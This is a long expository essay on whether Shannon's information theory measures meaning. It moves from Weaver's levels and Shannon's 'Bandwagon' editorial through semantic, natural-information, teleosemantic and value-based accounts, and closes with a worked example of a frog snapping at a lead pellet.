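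The relabelling result supports the claim that bits don't measure meaning, but it doesn't quite prove it, because "attack" and "retreat" could differ in meaning and still contain the same amount of it, as a liter of milk and a liter of paint have the same volume. Replacing the two orders with "blug" and "fip", which appear in no codebook, removes this possibility. The entropy is still 0.81 bits, but there is no longer any meaning for it to measure. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, also concluded that a message heavily loaded with meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent in information.

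Neither the sentence nor the relabelling result supports the claim that information and meaning are unconnected. Weaver pointed out that the engineering can matter to meaning even if it doesn't depend on meaning. A single binary digit can distinguish at most two orders, so under any codebook, headquarters needs more than one digit to choose among attacking, retreating, holding the line and digging in. Capacity limits how many differences in meaning a channel can convey, whatever the meanings are. And if a scout sends a 1 on seeing enemy cavalry, the mutual information between the digit and the cavalry measures a correlation with a physical entity, which is one of the two things Shannon said meaning was.

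Many philosophers nevertheless took the exclusion as a warning against using the theory. According to Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, they were slower to apply it to minds and meaning than to knowledge, largely because of Shannon's remark. Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, uses the word "lore" for the belief that the theory can analyze only the quantity of information and not its content. Isaac's historical evidence comes from Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and other British codebreakers independently developed much the same mathematics during the Second World War. They wanted to know what German messages meant, so they used logarithms of probabilities to weigh how strongly an intercepted string of letters favored one interpretation over another.

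Isaac proposes describing the content of an event by how it changes the probability of every other event. This description keeps the labels that entropy averages away, so a one-to-one relabelling no longer makes "attack" and "retreat" equivalent. On his view, events carry meaning about one another wherever Shannon's theory applies. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Andrea Scarantino disagree because the items in a message set need not stand for anything outside it. Isaac accepts this premise but replies that correlated items still convey something about each other.

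Much of this dispute is over whether correlation counts as meaning. Isaac defends the kind of meaning smoke has as a sign of fire, and distinguishes it from the conventional meaning of words. That is enough to refute the claim that Shannon information has no connection to meaning. But the number of bits still doesn't measure meaning, because Isaac needs a list of numbers, one for each possibility, while Shannon's formulas give a single average.

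### Scripture, noise, "yes" and a second copy

Weaver imagined a source that chooses between two messages, the text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The transmitter sends a 0 for the Bible and a 1 for "Yes", and if the two are equally likely, each choice conveys one bit of information. The 0 only identifies which message was chosen, so the receiving office must already have a copy of the Bible, just as the Boston telegraph office had the list of standard greetings. Replacing the Bible with an equally long book of gibberish would not change the amount of information.

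Entropy also fails to separate meaningful text from nonsense when the text is sent letter by letter. A cipher that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet turns "In the beginning" into "Jo uif cfhjoojoh". This is a one-to-one relabelling, so the entropy doesn't change. The result looks like nonsense, but anyone with the key can read it. A machine could produce real nonsense by picking letters at random according to the Bible's letter statistics, much as Shannon did to imitate English. An engineer relying on those same statistics would assign this nonsense the same entropy as the Bible.

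Completely random typing has the highest entropy. With 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, each character has an entropy of 4.75 bits, so a page of 2,000 characters comes to about 9,500 bits. Weaver put the redundancy of English, the share of a text that the statistics of the language determine, at about 50%, and expected the true figure to be a little higher. A page of English therefore comes to about 4,750 bits or less. Ranking the random page above the English one would be ridiculous as a measure of meaning, but it is correct as a measure of how many binary digits it takes to transmit each page exactly, because the random page has no regularities that a code could exploit. Random messages can also matter to people. Someone with a lottery ticket wants every digit of the winning numbers, which are as random as the organizers can make them.

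Noise on a line can raise the entropy of the received signal. In the armies' example, the digits sent have an entropy of 0.81 bits and the digits received have 0.88. Weaver remarked that this sounds as though the noise were beneficial, and called it a "semantic trap" for anyone who forgets that "information" here refers to uncertainty about a selection. Of the 0.88 bits, 0.47 come from the noise, and subtracting them leaves the mutual information of 0.41. If noise flipped half the digits, the received entropy would rise to a full bit and the mutual information would fall to zero. The subtraction requires someone to choose which variable counts as the message. A physicist studying the interference would treat the noise as the message and the army's orders as a nuisance.

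"Yes" could answer "Did the parcel arrive?" or "Will you marry me?" If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the answer carries one bit in either case. If the person asking about the parcel was already 99% sure that it had arrived, the answer carries only 0.08 bits on average. The number of bits depends on how likely each answer is, not on whether the question is about a parcel or a marriage. The meaning of "yes" depends on the question, which isn't part of the answer.

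In the codebook example, the meaning changed while the number of bits stayed fixed. The reverse happens when a message is repeated. If the Boston office delivers ARRIVE TUESDAY twice, the second sheet means the same as the first and is true under the same conditions. But the second sheet adds zero bits for someone who has read the first, because that reader has no uncertainty left for it to remove.

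A second copy sometimes adds information. On the armies' noisy line, sending each digit twice, with independent errors, raises the mutual information from 0.41 to 0.60 bits. If the telegraph office repeats only urgent telegrams, the brother learns from the second sheet that the matter is urgent. Sending the text twice is then itself a selection, so an engineer would have to include "once" and "twice" in the set of possible messages.

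### Whose messages, and whose probabilities?

It makes no sense to ask how many bits ARRIVE TUESDAY contains without saying what else the telegram might have been and how likely each alternative was. If a message has probability *p*, the selection of that message settles log₂(1/*p*) bits. Different people can reasonably use different values of *p* for the same telegram:

| Who calculates | Possible messages | Bits |
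|---|---|---|
| A designer with no knowledge of the traffic | Any 14 characters, equally likely | 66.6 |
| A brother who expects a visit sometime this week | Seven days, equally likely | 2.8 |
| A brother who is 90% sure of Tuesday | Seven days, Tuesday at 0.9 | 0.15 |
| A brother who has already heard by telephone | One | 0 |

Weaver warned that attaching a number to a single message like this is convenient but misleading. The brother who is 90% sure of Tuesday will usually learn very little, but a telegram naming Friday would surprise him. If the other six days are equally likely, his sister's telegram gives him 0.73 bits on average.

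None of these people has made a mistake. Isaac notes that Shannon's theory requires a probability distribution but works with one from any source and under any interpretation of probability. The probabilities can be long-run frequencies, physical tendencies or someone's degrees of belief.

The figures still aren't arbitrary, because the number of bits follows once the messages and probabilities are fixed, and a company that misjudges its traffic will have to send extra digits. The purpose of the calculation determines which messages and probabilities to use. A designer sizing a line needs the statistics of all the customers, and a psychologist asking how much the brother learned needs the brother's expectations. It is a mistake to use the figure for one purpose to answer the other question, for instance by concluding that the brother learned 66.6 bits. A telegraph company's records at least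 show what its line has to carry. Nobody drew up a list of messages for the optic nerve, so a scientist who gives its traffic in bits per second has to choose one.

### Weaver's three levels

Weaver hoped that the theory would eventually cover meaning. He divided the problems of communication into three levels. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately symbols can be transmitted. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely the symbols convey the desired meaning. Level C, the effectiveness problem, is how well the received meaning leads to the desired conduct. Communication fails at Level A if noise flips the digit on its way to the garrison, at Level B if the digit arrives intact but the garrison looks it up in the wrong codebook, and at Level C if the garrison understands the order to attack but does not obey it.

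Weaver did not think Level B was easy. If one person suspects that another hasn't understood, asking "Do you understand me?" won't show whether they have, because the other may say "Certainly" without having understood the question. His footnote describes the horses of Elberfeld, which seemed to have remarkable linguistic and mathematical abilities until a critic showed that they were reacting to movements of the trainer's head. The horses spelled out "No" when their owner asked them whether they could see such small movements.

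Weaver's best argument for extending the theory upward is that Levels B and C can use only the accuracy that Level A makes possible, so any limit on the signals also limits meaning and influence. This is correct, but it doesn't support his further claim that the theory of Level A is, to a significant degree, also a theory of the other two. The capacity of a telephone line limits how much two people can tell each other in a minute, but knowing that capacity doesn't explain how their words refer to anything.

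Weaver expected the upper levels to need only minor additions to Shannon's diagram, such as a "semantic receiver", which would decode the message a second time to suit the audience, and "semantic noise", for unintended distortions of meaning. But building a semantic receiver requires knowing which interpretation is correct, which a theory of meaning is supposed to supply. Weaver also suggested, "by direct analogy", that overloading an audience's capacity causes general confusion, as overloading a channel does. That may be true of audiences, but Shannon's theorem can't establish it unless someone specifies the inputs, the outputs and the probabilities that connect them, and Weaver did not.

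Weaver proposed using statistics to study context. After "in the event", for example, the next word is quite likely to be "that" and very unlikely to be "elephant". He thought the mathematics of such sequences was particularly promising for semantics because it deals with context, one of the most difficult aspects of meaning. He claimed less for the theory as a whole than its reputation suggests. He thought it had cleared away enough confusion that people were now, perhaps for the first time, ready for a real theory of meaning.

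### Objections at the Macy conferences

Some of Shannon's contemporaries thought that a theory of information should have included meaning. They argued about it at the Macy conferences, held in New York between 1946 and 1953, where engineers, neurophysiologists, psychologists and anthropologists discussed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Participants borrowed freely from one another. For example, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used "information" when discussing initiation rituals, although nobody had specified a set of possible messages or their probabilities.

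Shannon resisted such extensions. After the psychologist Alex Bavelas gave a talk on communication in groups, Shannon said that he didn't see too close a connection between it and information as engineers used the term. His own problem was to find the best encoding of symbols, whereas Bavelas was asking what to send and to whom. Shannon suggested that if Bavelas wanted to speak of information in a person's mind, he could use "subjective probabilities" to distinguish it from information in a channel.

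Donald MacKay, a British physicist (not the MacKay of the disk-drive example), disliked that suggestion. "Subjective" sounded unscientific to that audience, and MacKay thought that a message's effect on its receiver was a proper subject for measurement. He called Shannon's quantity selective information, because it concerns the choice of one item from a set. He argued that a second quantity was also needed, structural information, which indicates how a message should be interpreted. Suppose a speaker makes a remark that offends everyone and then adds, "I was joking." The speaker has selected those words from the available sentences, but they also change how the listeners interpret the earlier remark. MacKay wanted to measure structural information by the change it produced in the listener. *What is Information?* quotes his 1969 formula that information is "a distinction that makes a difference".

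MacKay's approach gives a better answer to the question about the brother than the designer's statistics do, because it starts with what the brother already thinks. But it gives a different value for every listener, and calculating any of those values requires a mathematical model of how messages change a mind, which nobody had, so a telephone company couldn't use it to plan a cable. MacKay and Shannon agreed about what Shannon's measure leaves out, but disagreed about whether a science of information could leave it out too. American engineers mostly followed Shannon because they could calculate his quantity.

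### "The Bandwagon"

By the mid-1950s, information theory had become fashionable well beyond engineering. *TMI*, a chapter in Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon, describes a long 1953 feature in *Fortune* that ranked the theory with relativity and quantum theory. Shannon had read a draft and asked the magazine to tone down the comparison, but it did not. One paper of the time proposed using information theory to analyze birdsong, since birds also have to communicate despite noise. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, chair of the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked in its newsletter whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

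Shannon answered in a 1956 editorial, "The Bandwagon", writing that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He described it as, at its core, a branch of mathematics whose basic results had a very specific aim, one not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics or the other social sciences. He warned that a few exciting words such as "information", "entropy" and "redundancy" would not solve everyone's problems. Robert Fano of MIT later said that neither he nor Shannon liked the name "information theory", because the theory is about the *transmission* of information.

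The editorial leaves room for applications to minds and brains. Shannon expected many of the theory's concepts to prove useful in other fields and thought some results were already quite promising. He objected to treating an application as "a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain", when it required hypotheses and slow experimental work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* also quotes his remark that a single concept of information could hardly be expected to account satisfactorily for all the possible applications of the field.

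For the birdsong project, a researcher would first decide which differences between songs make them different messages. The researcher could then record how often the birds sing each one and calculate an entropy. But two songs that look distinct on the recordings may be interchangeable to the birds, and to find out, the researcher would have to play the songs to other birds and watch how they respond.

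## Ways of adding meaning to the measure

If birds dive for cover whenever they hear a certain song, a researcher will suspect that the song means something like "hawk". Entropy and mutual information can't express that meaning, so researchers have proposed other quantities to capture semantic content, which is how a message or state represents the world, and so what could make it true or false. Some proposals start from the possibilities a sentence rules out, and others from reliable connections between events. Later proposals also consider how animals use a signal, or how much the information benefits them.

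### Counting the worlds a sentence rules out

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, applied Shannon's logarithm to sentences. They worked with small artificial languages in which an atomic sentence applies one predicate to one name, as in "the tank is full". A possible world, in their theory, is one way of making every atomic sentence either true or false. Three atomic sentences *p*, *q* and *r* allow 2³ = 8 worlds. Let *m*(*s*) be the share of worlds in which the sentence *s* is true, with every world counting equally. The amount of information in *s* is then

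inf(*s*) = −log₂ *m*(*s*).

The sentence "*p* and *q*" is true in two of the eight worlds, so it carries 2 bits. "*p* or *q*" is true in six of them and carries 0.415 bits. "*p* and *q* and *r*" is true in one and carries 3 bits, while "*p* or not *p*" is true in all eight and carries none.

The theory has a second measure, cont(*s*) = 1 − *m*(*s*), which is the share of worlds that the sentence rules out. It is needed because the two measures add up under different conditions. The sentences *p* and *q* carry one bit each and two bits together, since learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Each rules out half the worlds, but together they rule out only three quarters, because a quarter of the worlds make both false. The shares do add up for "*p* or *q*" and "*p* or not *q*", which each rule out a different quarter of the worlds. Together these sentences are equivalent to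 *p*, which rules out half. Their bits sum to only 0.83, although *p* carries one bit.

Unlike Shannon's, these calculations depend on what follows logically from what. The number of bits still doesn't identify what a sentence means, since *p* and "not *p*" carry one bit each. The two sentences rule out different worlds, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel treated the set of worlds a sentence rules out as its content, separate from the amount of information it carries.

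To calculate an amount, someone must first list the worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sentences of English would require infinitely many. Even a language with two predicates and three names has six atomic sentences and 64 worlds. Giving every world the same weight also makes it impossible to learn from experience. If "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on are atomic sentences, equal weighting makes them independent, so after a thousand black ravens the next one still has a 50% chance of being black. Carnap preferred a different weighting in his own work on induction.

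Deduction is also a problem for this measure. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out no world that the premises left open, so it adds zero bits to them. By this measure, a mathematician who proves a surprising theorem from known axioms adds no information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel replied that there could be another sense of information, "psychological information for the person P", in which a logical truth carries a good deal.

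Critics have objected most to the theory's treatment of contradictions. "*p* and not *p*" is true in no world, so it rules out all of them, and inf(*s*) is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this because their measure is of how much a sentence asserts, not whether it is true, and they described a contradiction as "too informative to be true". But a forecast that it will both rain and not rain at the same place and hour doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

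### Requiring truth

The philosopher Luciano Floridi traced the problem to the separation of information from truth. In his theory, published in 2004, data count as semantic information only if they are well formed, meaningful and true. He then measures how informative a statement is by its distance θ from the actual situation:

ι = 1 − θ².

A completely accurate description has a distance of 0 and an informativeness of 1. Negative distances measure inaccuracy, down to −1, which Floridi reserves for contradictions. Positive distances measure vacuity, up to 1 for statements that are true in every world. Both extremes should therefore have an informativeness of 0.

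False statements can have a positive score in this scheme, although Floridi doesn't count them as information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The false statement "There will be 201 people" would be more useful to the caterer than the true statement "There will be between 100 and 200 people."

Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, shows that Floridi's way of calculating distance doesn't remove the paradox. When a statement lists several claims, its inaccuracy is the fraction that are wrong, written as a negative distance. "*p* and not *p*" makes two claims, and exactly one is wrong whatever the facts are, so its distance is −½ and its informativeness is 0.75. A list of six claims that are all wrong gets a distance of −1, the value reserved for contradictions,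 even though it describes a possible world. Floridi could stipulate that contradictions score zero, but the formula would not then explain why.

Coghill proposes a replacement that measures vacuity and misinformation on separate axes. It gives contradictions a score of zero, but it also gives every statement the same score as its negation. If *p* and *q* are both true, "*p* and *q*" scores 1, and so does the false statement "*p* and *q* are not both true". Coghill defends this with the puzzle of two doors, one leading to a fortune and the other to death. A visitor who knows that one guard always lies can ask that guard which door to take and choose the other. But this works only because the visitor knows the answer is a lie. The garrison with the wrong codebook did not know about the mix-up, so it could not correct its orders this way.

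Lu (2025), in *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, penalizes error directly. Lu gives each statement a truth function *T*, which states how true it is in each situation *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The information that the statement conveys about the actual situation is

*I* = log₂ (*T*(*x*) / average *T*),

where the average runs over all situations, weighted by their probabilities. This equals the logical content of the statement minus a distortion. Shannon's rate-distortion theory asks the user for a distance function, and Lu derives one from the truth function instead.

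Suppose the caterer considers every attendance from 1 to 400 equally likely and hears that "about 200" people will come. Suppose also that the truth of "about 200" is 1 at exactly 200 and falls off along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If exactly 200 people come, the statement conveyed 4 bits. If 210 come, it conveyed 3.3 bits. If 230 come, it conveyed −2.5 bits, and the caterer would have been better off without it. A looser reading, with a standard deviation of 50, conveys only 1.7 bits if 200 people come but still 1.4 bits if 230 do. A more precise statement conveys more when it is right but does more damage when it is wrong, which fits how people judge forecasts.

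Lu derives truth functions from samples of how people use a label. A label's degree of truth for a kind of thing is the rate at which people apply it to that kind, divided by the rate for the kind they apply it to most often. If children call every robin a bird and also call one airplane in ten a bird, "bird" is 0.1 true of airplanes by this method. A regular mistake then becomes part of the word's meaning. To count it as a mistake, a theory has to get the meaning of "bird" from something other than the overall pattern of use.

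### Why Dretske demanded certainty

Logical content belongs to sentences, which have meanings because people share a language. Smoke indicates fire without any such agreement. This is an example of natural information, which is what one event indicates about another because the two are reliably connected. The philosopher Fred Dretske hoped to explain knowledge and belief in terms of natural information, and *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) summarizes the theory from his 1981 book. He regarded natural information as the raw material out of which minds developed, so it had to exist before there was anyone to interpret it.

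Shannon's averages did not suit this purpose, because people learn from particular signals. As Dretske remarks, it is possible to average *how much* information two messages carry, but there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He defined what a single signal carries as follows:

A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r* and the receiver's background knowledge *k*, but less than 1 given *k* alone.

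For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if its reading makes that certain. Background knowledge can change what a signal carries. If a chess player knows that an opponent's knight is on one of two squares, a message that it is not on the first carries the information that it is on the second.

Dretske gave three arguments against settling for a high probability such as 0.9:

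- *Combining facts.* A signal could make *F* 91% likely and *G* 91% likely, yet leave the combination of *F* and *G* below 90%. It would then carry the information that *F* and the information that *G*, but not the information that both hold.
- *Passing information on.* If *C* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *A*, then *C* should carry the information that *A*. Dretske called this the xerox principle. With two links of 91% each, the probability across the whole chain can drop to about 83%, so information would get lost although each link had passed it on.
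- *Knowing.* Someone draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. It is probably red, but the person doesn't *know* that it is red. Similarly, nobody knows before a fair lottery with a million tickets that a particular ticket will lose.

Because Dretske's definition requires certainty, ordinary noisy signals carry almost no information by that definition. On the telegraph line that flips one digit in a hundred, an arriving 1 makes it 99% likely that the transmitter sent a 1. That falls short of certainty, so the arriving 1 doesn't carry the information that the transmitter sent a 1. The same is true of every other digit on the line, even though the line transmits 919 bits a second. At most, an arriving 1 carries the information that the transmitter *probably* sent a 1.

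Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary published alongside Dretske's summary, considered this absurd as a description of science. Particle counters always miss some particles and register others that were not there, and physicists had reported the standard errors of their measurements for over a century. He also rejected the first two arguments for certainty. A conclusion that depends on several uncertain premises *should* be less certain than each of them, and copies of copies do deteriorate. Shannon's theory supports him on copying, since mutual information can fall at each link in a chain of noisy lines. The bag of balls is a better argument, but it supports only a strict standard for knowledge. A person can have information without having knowledge, as when a lawyer's office knows its employee's travel plans but not exactly where he is.

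Dretske responds that every probability assumes a fixed background. A voltmeter's spring might break, but engineers ignore that possibility when they calculate what the pointer indicates, just as people call a refrigerator empty although it contains air. If every conceivable failure counted, no instrument would carry information about anything. This answer is reasonable for far-fetched possibilities but less convincing for common ones. A ringing doorbell usually means a visitor, but sometimes children press the button and run away, and no householder would treat the absence of such pranks as a fixed condition.

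### How can anything be wrong?

Requiring certainty also rules out false information. If a signal carries the information that *s* is *F* only when this is certain, then *s* must be *F*. Dretske welcomed this result and compared false information to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck. But he also wanted to explain beliefs in terms of information, and the certainty requirement makes that difficult because beliefs can be false.

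His solution was that a type of state can acquire the function of carrying a certain piece of information, even though a particular instance may fail to carry it. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry the information that there is water, and it still means water where a careless mapmaker has used it for dry land. He thought that states in the brain acquire this function through learning. A child learns "bird" from examples and corrections until some internal structure responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", a structure whose function is to carry information about birds has responded to something else, so the child has a false belief.

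The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the weakness of such accounts famous as the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a state that occurs when a person sees a dog but also after a blow to the head. A causal theory has to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". It also has to explain why the child's structure means "bird" and not "bird or airplane". If it means "bird or airplane", the child was right about the airplane. The lack of airplanes in the training doesn't solve the problem, because the child would have responded to one in the same way if the training had included it.

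### Raising a probability

Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), drops the demand for certainty. A signal carries natural information about a state of affairs whenever it changes the probability of that state, given some background data. The amount is

log₂ (probability given the signal and the data / probability given the data alone).

The information a signal carries about a state is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. Averaging this quantity over all combinations of signal and state gives Shannon's mutual information. On this measure, a vervet monkey's eagle alarm call carries information about eagles even if the monkeys sometimes raise false alarms.

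Dretske had also tried to measure the information in a single signal, but part of his formula was still an average. Suppose a source has four equally likely states, and a signal changes their probabilities to 7%, 80%, 7% and 6%. His formula gives 0.96 bits for each of the four states, even though the signal has made three of them less likely. Scarantino's gives 1.68 bits for the state that is now 80% likely and about −2 bits for each of the others.

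Knowing how much a signal changes a probability still isn't enough to decide what to believe. A medical test result that raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 2% carries one bit of information about the disease, but the patient has a 98% chance of not having it. Scarantino therefore includes both the change in each state's probability and its final probability in the content of a signal.

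Scarantino also allows a signal to carry information about something that isn't there. The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that fever is a sign of measles only in a patient who actually has measles. Scarantino replies with a patient who has a 10% chance of measles and a 10% chance of flu. Suppose fever raises the chance of measles to 99% and the chance of flu to 10.01%. If the patient turns out to have flu, then on Millikan's view the fever was a sign of flu and not of measles, even though it gave a doctor almost no extra reason to suspect flu.

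Millikan's other objection concerned which cases the probabilities describe. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, swimming toward magnetic north takes them down into water with less oxygen, which suits them. In the southern hemisphere, the same direction takes them up. The probability that the magnet points toward less oxygen therefore depends on whether one counts northern waters, the whole ocean or some arbitrary patch of it. Scarantino replies that this probability has no definite value until someone specifies the background data, and that an explanation of an animal's behavior should use the data available to the animal. Once those data are fixed, the amount of information is as objective as a car's speed relative to a given observer.

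This gives up Dretske's hope of finding information in the world independently of any possible receiver. It also leaves error unexplained. If an alarm call raises the probability of an eagle to 90% and there is no eagle, the call hasn't indicated anything false, because the probability given the call was still 90%. Piccinini and Scarantino, in *Computation and information*, use the possibility of error to separate natural information from representation, in which one thing stands for another and can do so wrongly.

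### Signals and the animals that use them

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied how signals acquire content when senders and receivers adapt to each other. In his 2010 account, the content of a signal is the whole list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the possible states. Take two equally likely states, "eagle" and "no eagle", and a call that makes "eagle" 90% likely. The entries are

log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 for "eagle" and log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) = −2.32 for "no eagle".

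The entries average 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits when weighted by the new probabilities. If each entry keeps its label, the list shows what the call is about, as Isaac's description of content does.

Skyrms also derived from the list the statement that the actual state is one of those the signal hasn't ruled out. For the alarm call, this statement is "eagle or no eagle", which is uninformative. According to Scarantino, the philosopher Jonathan Birch objected that such a statement can never be false. A signal that sometimes occurs in a given state hasn't ruled that state out, so the statement always includes the actual state.

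Functional theories of content allow for falsehood because they base a signal's content on what the signal is for. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the function of a biological trait is the effect that explains why natural selection favored it. Salivary glands have the function of secreting saliva because secreting it helped earlier animals. A signaling system can fail to perform its function, just as a gland can.

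Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, the animal or mechanism that responds to it. *Teleosemantics* applies the distinction to vervet monkeys, which respond to a leopard alarm by running into trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up, and to a snake alarm by looking down. The consumer's response determines what a call means, and the call is true when that response would help the monkeys survive. Running into a tree helps when there is a leopard, so the call that prompts it means "leopard", and it is false when a monkey gives it at the sight of a harmless antelope.

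A signal can even be false most of the time. Suppose a leopard is present on one occasion in a thousand, and a call raises the probability to one in ten. By Scarantino's measure, the call carries 6.6 bits about leopards, even though nine calls in ten are false alarms. A monkey loses little by running into a tree unnecessarily but may die if it ignores a leopard, so natural selection could preserve the call. The bacteria's magnets can also give a false signal. If someone carries a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, its magnet leads it up into water rich in oxygen. The magnet's alignment has the function of guiding the bacterium to water with less oxygen, so here it misrepresents where that water is.

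The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2007) argued that an account of meaning based on function also needs correlation to explain why signals are useful. If the calls had never been more common when leopards were near, we couldn't explain why responding to them helped. In his account, a signal carries correlational information about a condition if the condition is more likely when the signal occurs than when it doesn't, within some region and for a common natural reason. The signal's function then explains how it can be false.

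Functional content isn't measured in bits, because a content such as "leopard" is a condition under which a signal is true, not a quantity. It also depends on a history of selection. If a frog formed by chance, identical in every atom to one in a pond, none of its parts would have been selected for anything, so its brain states would have no content. When several conditions always occurred together in the past, selection may not determine which of them a signal is about.

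### What is the information worth?

John Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Laboratories, found a case in which bits have a definite value to the person who receives them. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who receives the results of contests over a noisy private wire, before the bookmaker has stopped taking bets. Suppose that two teams are equally likely to win, the wire is right 90% of the time and the bookmaker pays even money. A gambler who stakes everything on each tip will be ruined by the first wrong one, and a gambler who stakes very little will hardly profit. Kelly maximized the rate at which the gambler's capital grows in the long run. Here the best stake is 80% of current capital. Nine correct tips and one wrong one then multiply the capital by

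1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40,

which is an average of 0.53 doublings per bet. The mutual information between the tips and the results is also 0.53 bits per bet, and Kelly showed that the match is no accident.

The gambler's money depends on responding correctly to the tips. If coin tosses replace the tips, a gambler who still stakes 80% of the capital loses 40% of it per bet on average, a growth rate of −0.74 doublings per bet. Lu's formula gives the same figure, −0.74 bits, for a receiver who treats a useless signal as 90% reliable.

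The match between bits and growth also depends on the odds. If the bookmaker pays only 50 cents in winnings for each dollar staked, the best stake falls to 70% and the growth to 0.22 doublings per bet. If the bookmaker pays 10 cents, the gambler should not bet at all, so the wire has no value even though it still transmits 0.53 bits per contest. According to a standard textbook result, extra information raises the growth rate by exactly the mutual information. Lu objects that this ignores the money an investor can keep out of the market. The equality holds for a gambler who has to spread all the capital over the possible results, but most people can decline to bet.

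In *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert use survival instead of money to measure the value of information. They start with the mutual information between a system and its environment, then scramble the correlation and calculate how much worse the system maintains itself. Any drop shows that the system was relying on the correlation. They define semantic information as the part of the mutual information that the system needs to continue existing.

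Imagine a population of creatures whose food appears on the left or the right with equal probability. An internal state points each creature to the correct side 90% of the time, and those that go to the wrong side die. Exchanging the internal states among the creatures at random would scramble the correlation between state and food. The same number of states would point left as before, but they would match the food only by chance, and survival would fall from 90% to 50%.

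Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's viability by the entropy of its own state, with lower entropy meaning higher viability, because a living thing stays within a narrow range of states and a dead one decays into many. If there is one living state and 1,024 equally likely dead ones, the entropy is 1.47 bits with the correlation and 6 bits without it. Destroying 0.53 bits of mutual information thus lowers viability by 4.53 bits.

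Scrambling only part of the correlation shows which part matters. Suppose the internal state also registers whether it is day or night, which makes no difference to where the creature goes. The mutual information is then 1.53 bits. Scrambling the correlation with daylight does the creature no harm, so only 0.53 bits are semantic.

This method works on any system whose physics is known well enough, needs no evolutionary history and distinguishes useful correlations from useless ones. Its results depend on what counts as the system and on the length of time considered. A honeybee that stings a bear dies. If someone scrambled the correlation between bears and a bee's alarm, the bee would become alarmed at the wrong moments, sting less often and probably live longer. By this measure, the information has negative value for the bee but positive value for the hive, which keeps its honey.

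### A frog snaps at a pellet

Frogs catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things, and in a laboratory they also snap at lead pellets. Suppose that half the small objects passing a frog in its pond are flies and half are debris, and that when a certain cell in the frog's visual system fires, the object is a fly 90% of the time. An experimenter rolls a pellet past the frog. The cell fires, and the frog swallows the pellet.

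| Approach | What the firing carries | Is the firing false? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical content | 1 bit, if someone translates the firing as "There is a fly" | Yes, under that translation |
| Natural information, with certainty | Nothing about flies | No |
| Natural information, with probabilities | 0.85 bits about a fly, relative to the pond | No |
| Skyrms's list | 0.85 for "fly", −2.32 for "no fly" | No |
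| Function | "Food", with no number of bits | Yes |
| Value to the frog | Whatever part of the correlation keeps the frog alive | The question doesn't arise |

Logical content gives the expected answer only because someone has already translated the firing into a sentence about a fly. If the translation were "There is a small dark moving thing" instead, the firing would be true. Floridi requires information to be true, so on his account the fly sentence is no information rather than false information, but this requirement doesn't help us choose which sentence the firing should be translated into.

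The probabilistic measures give 0.85 bits for the fly because they use the statistics of the pond. The experimenter knows that the laboratory contains only pellets, so for the experimenter the probability of a fly remains zero after the firing. Neither calculation represents the frog as making a mistake. The frog relies heavily on the signal, which makes sense given the pond, but the signal is useless in the laboratory.

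Scrambling the cell's firing reveals the harm. In the pond, a frog whose cell fired at random moments would go hungry, so the correlation has positive value. In a laboratory full of pellets, the same change would make the frog miss more of them and might save its life, so the correlation has negative value there. But harm can occur without falsehood, because a frog that correctly detects a fly may also die if snapping at it attracts a heron.

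Function is the only approach in the table that can count the frog as wrong without relying on a translator, but its supporters disagree about what the frog's cell represents. Millikan thinks it represents food, because snapping helped earlier frogs only when it fed them. The philosopher Karen Neander argued that it represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. If she is right, the cell represented the pellet correctly, even though the pellet wasn't edible. More recordings from the cell would make the 90% figure more exact, but they would not settle this disagreement, because both philosophers can accept all the recordings.

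## What "information processing" can mean

A neuroscientist who writes that a frog's visual system "processes information" might mean that its cells transmit a certain number of bits, that their firing is reliably connected to passing flies, that the firing represents food, or that the system computes, as a pocket calculator does. In *Computation vs. information processing*, Piccinini and Scarantino (2010) treat these as separate claims and ask scientists to say which one they are defending.

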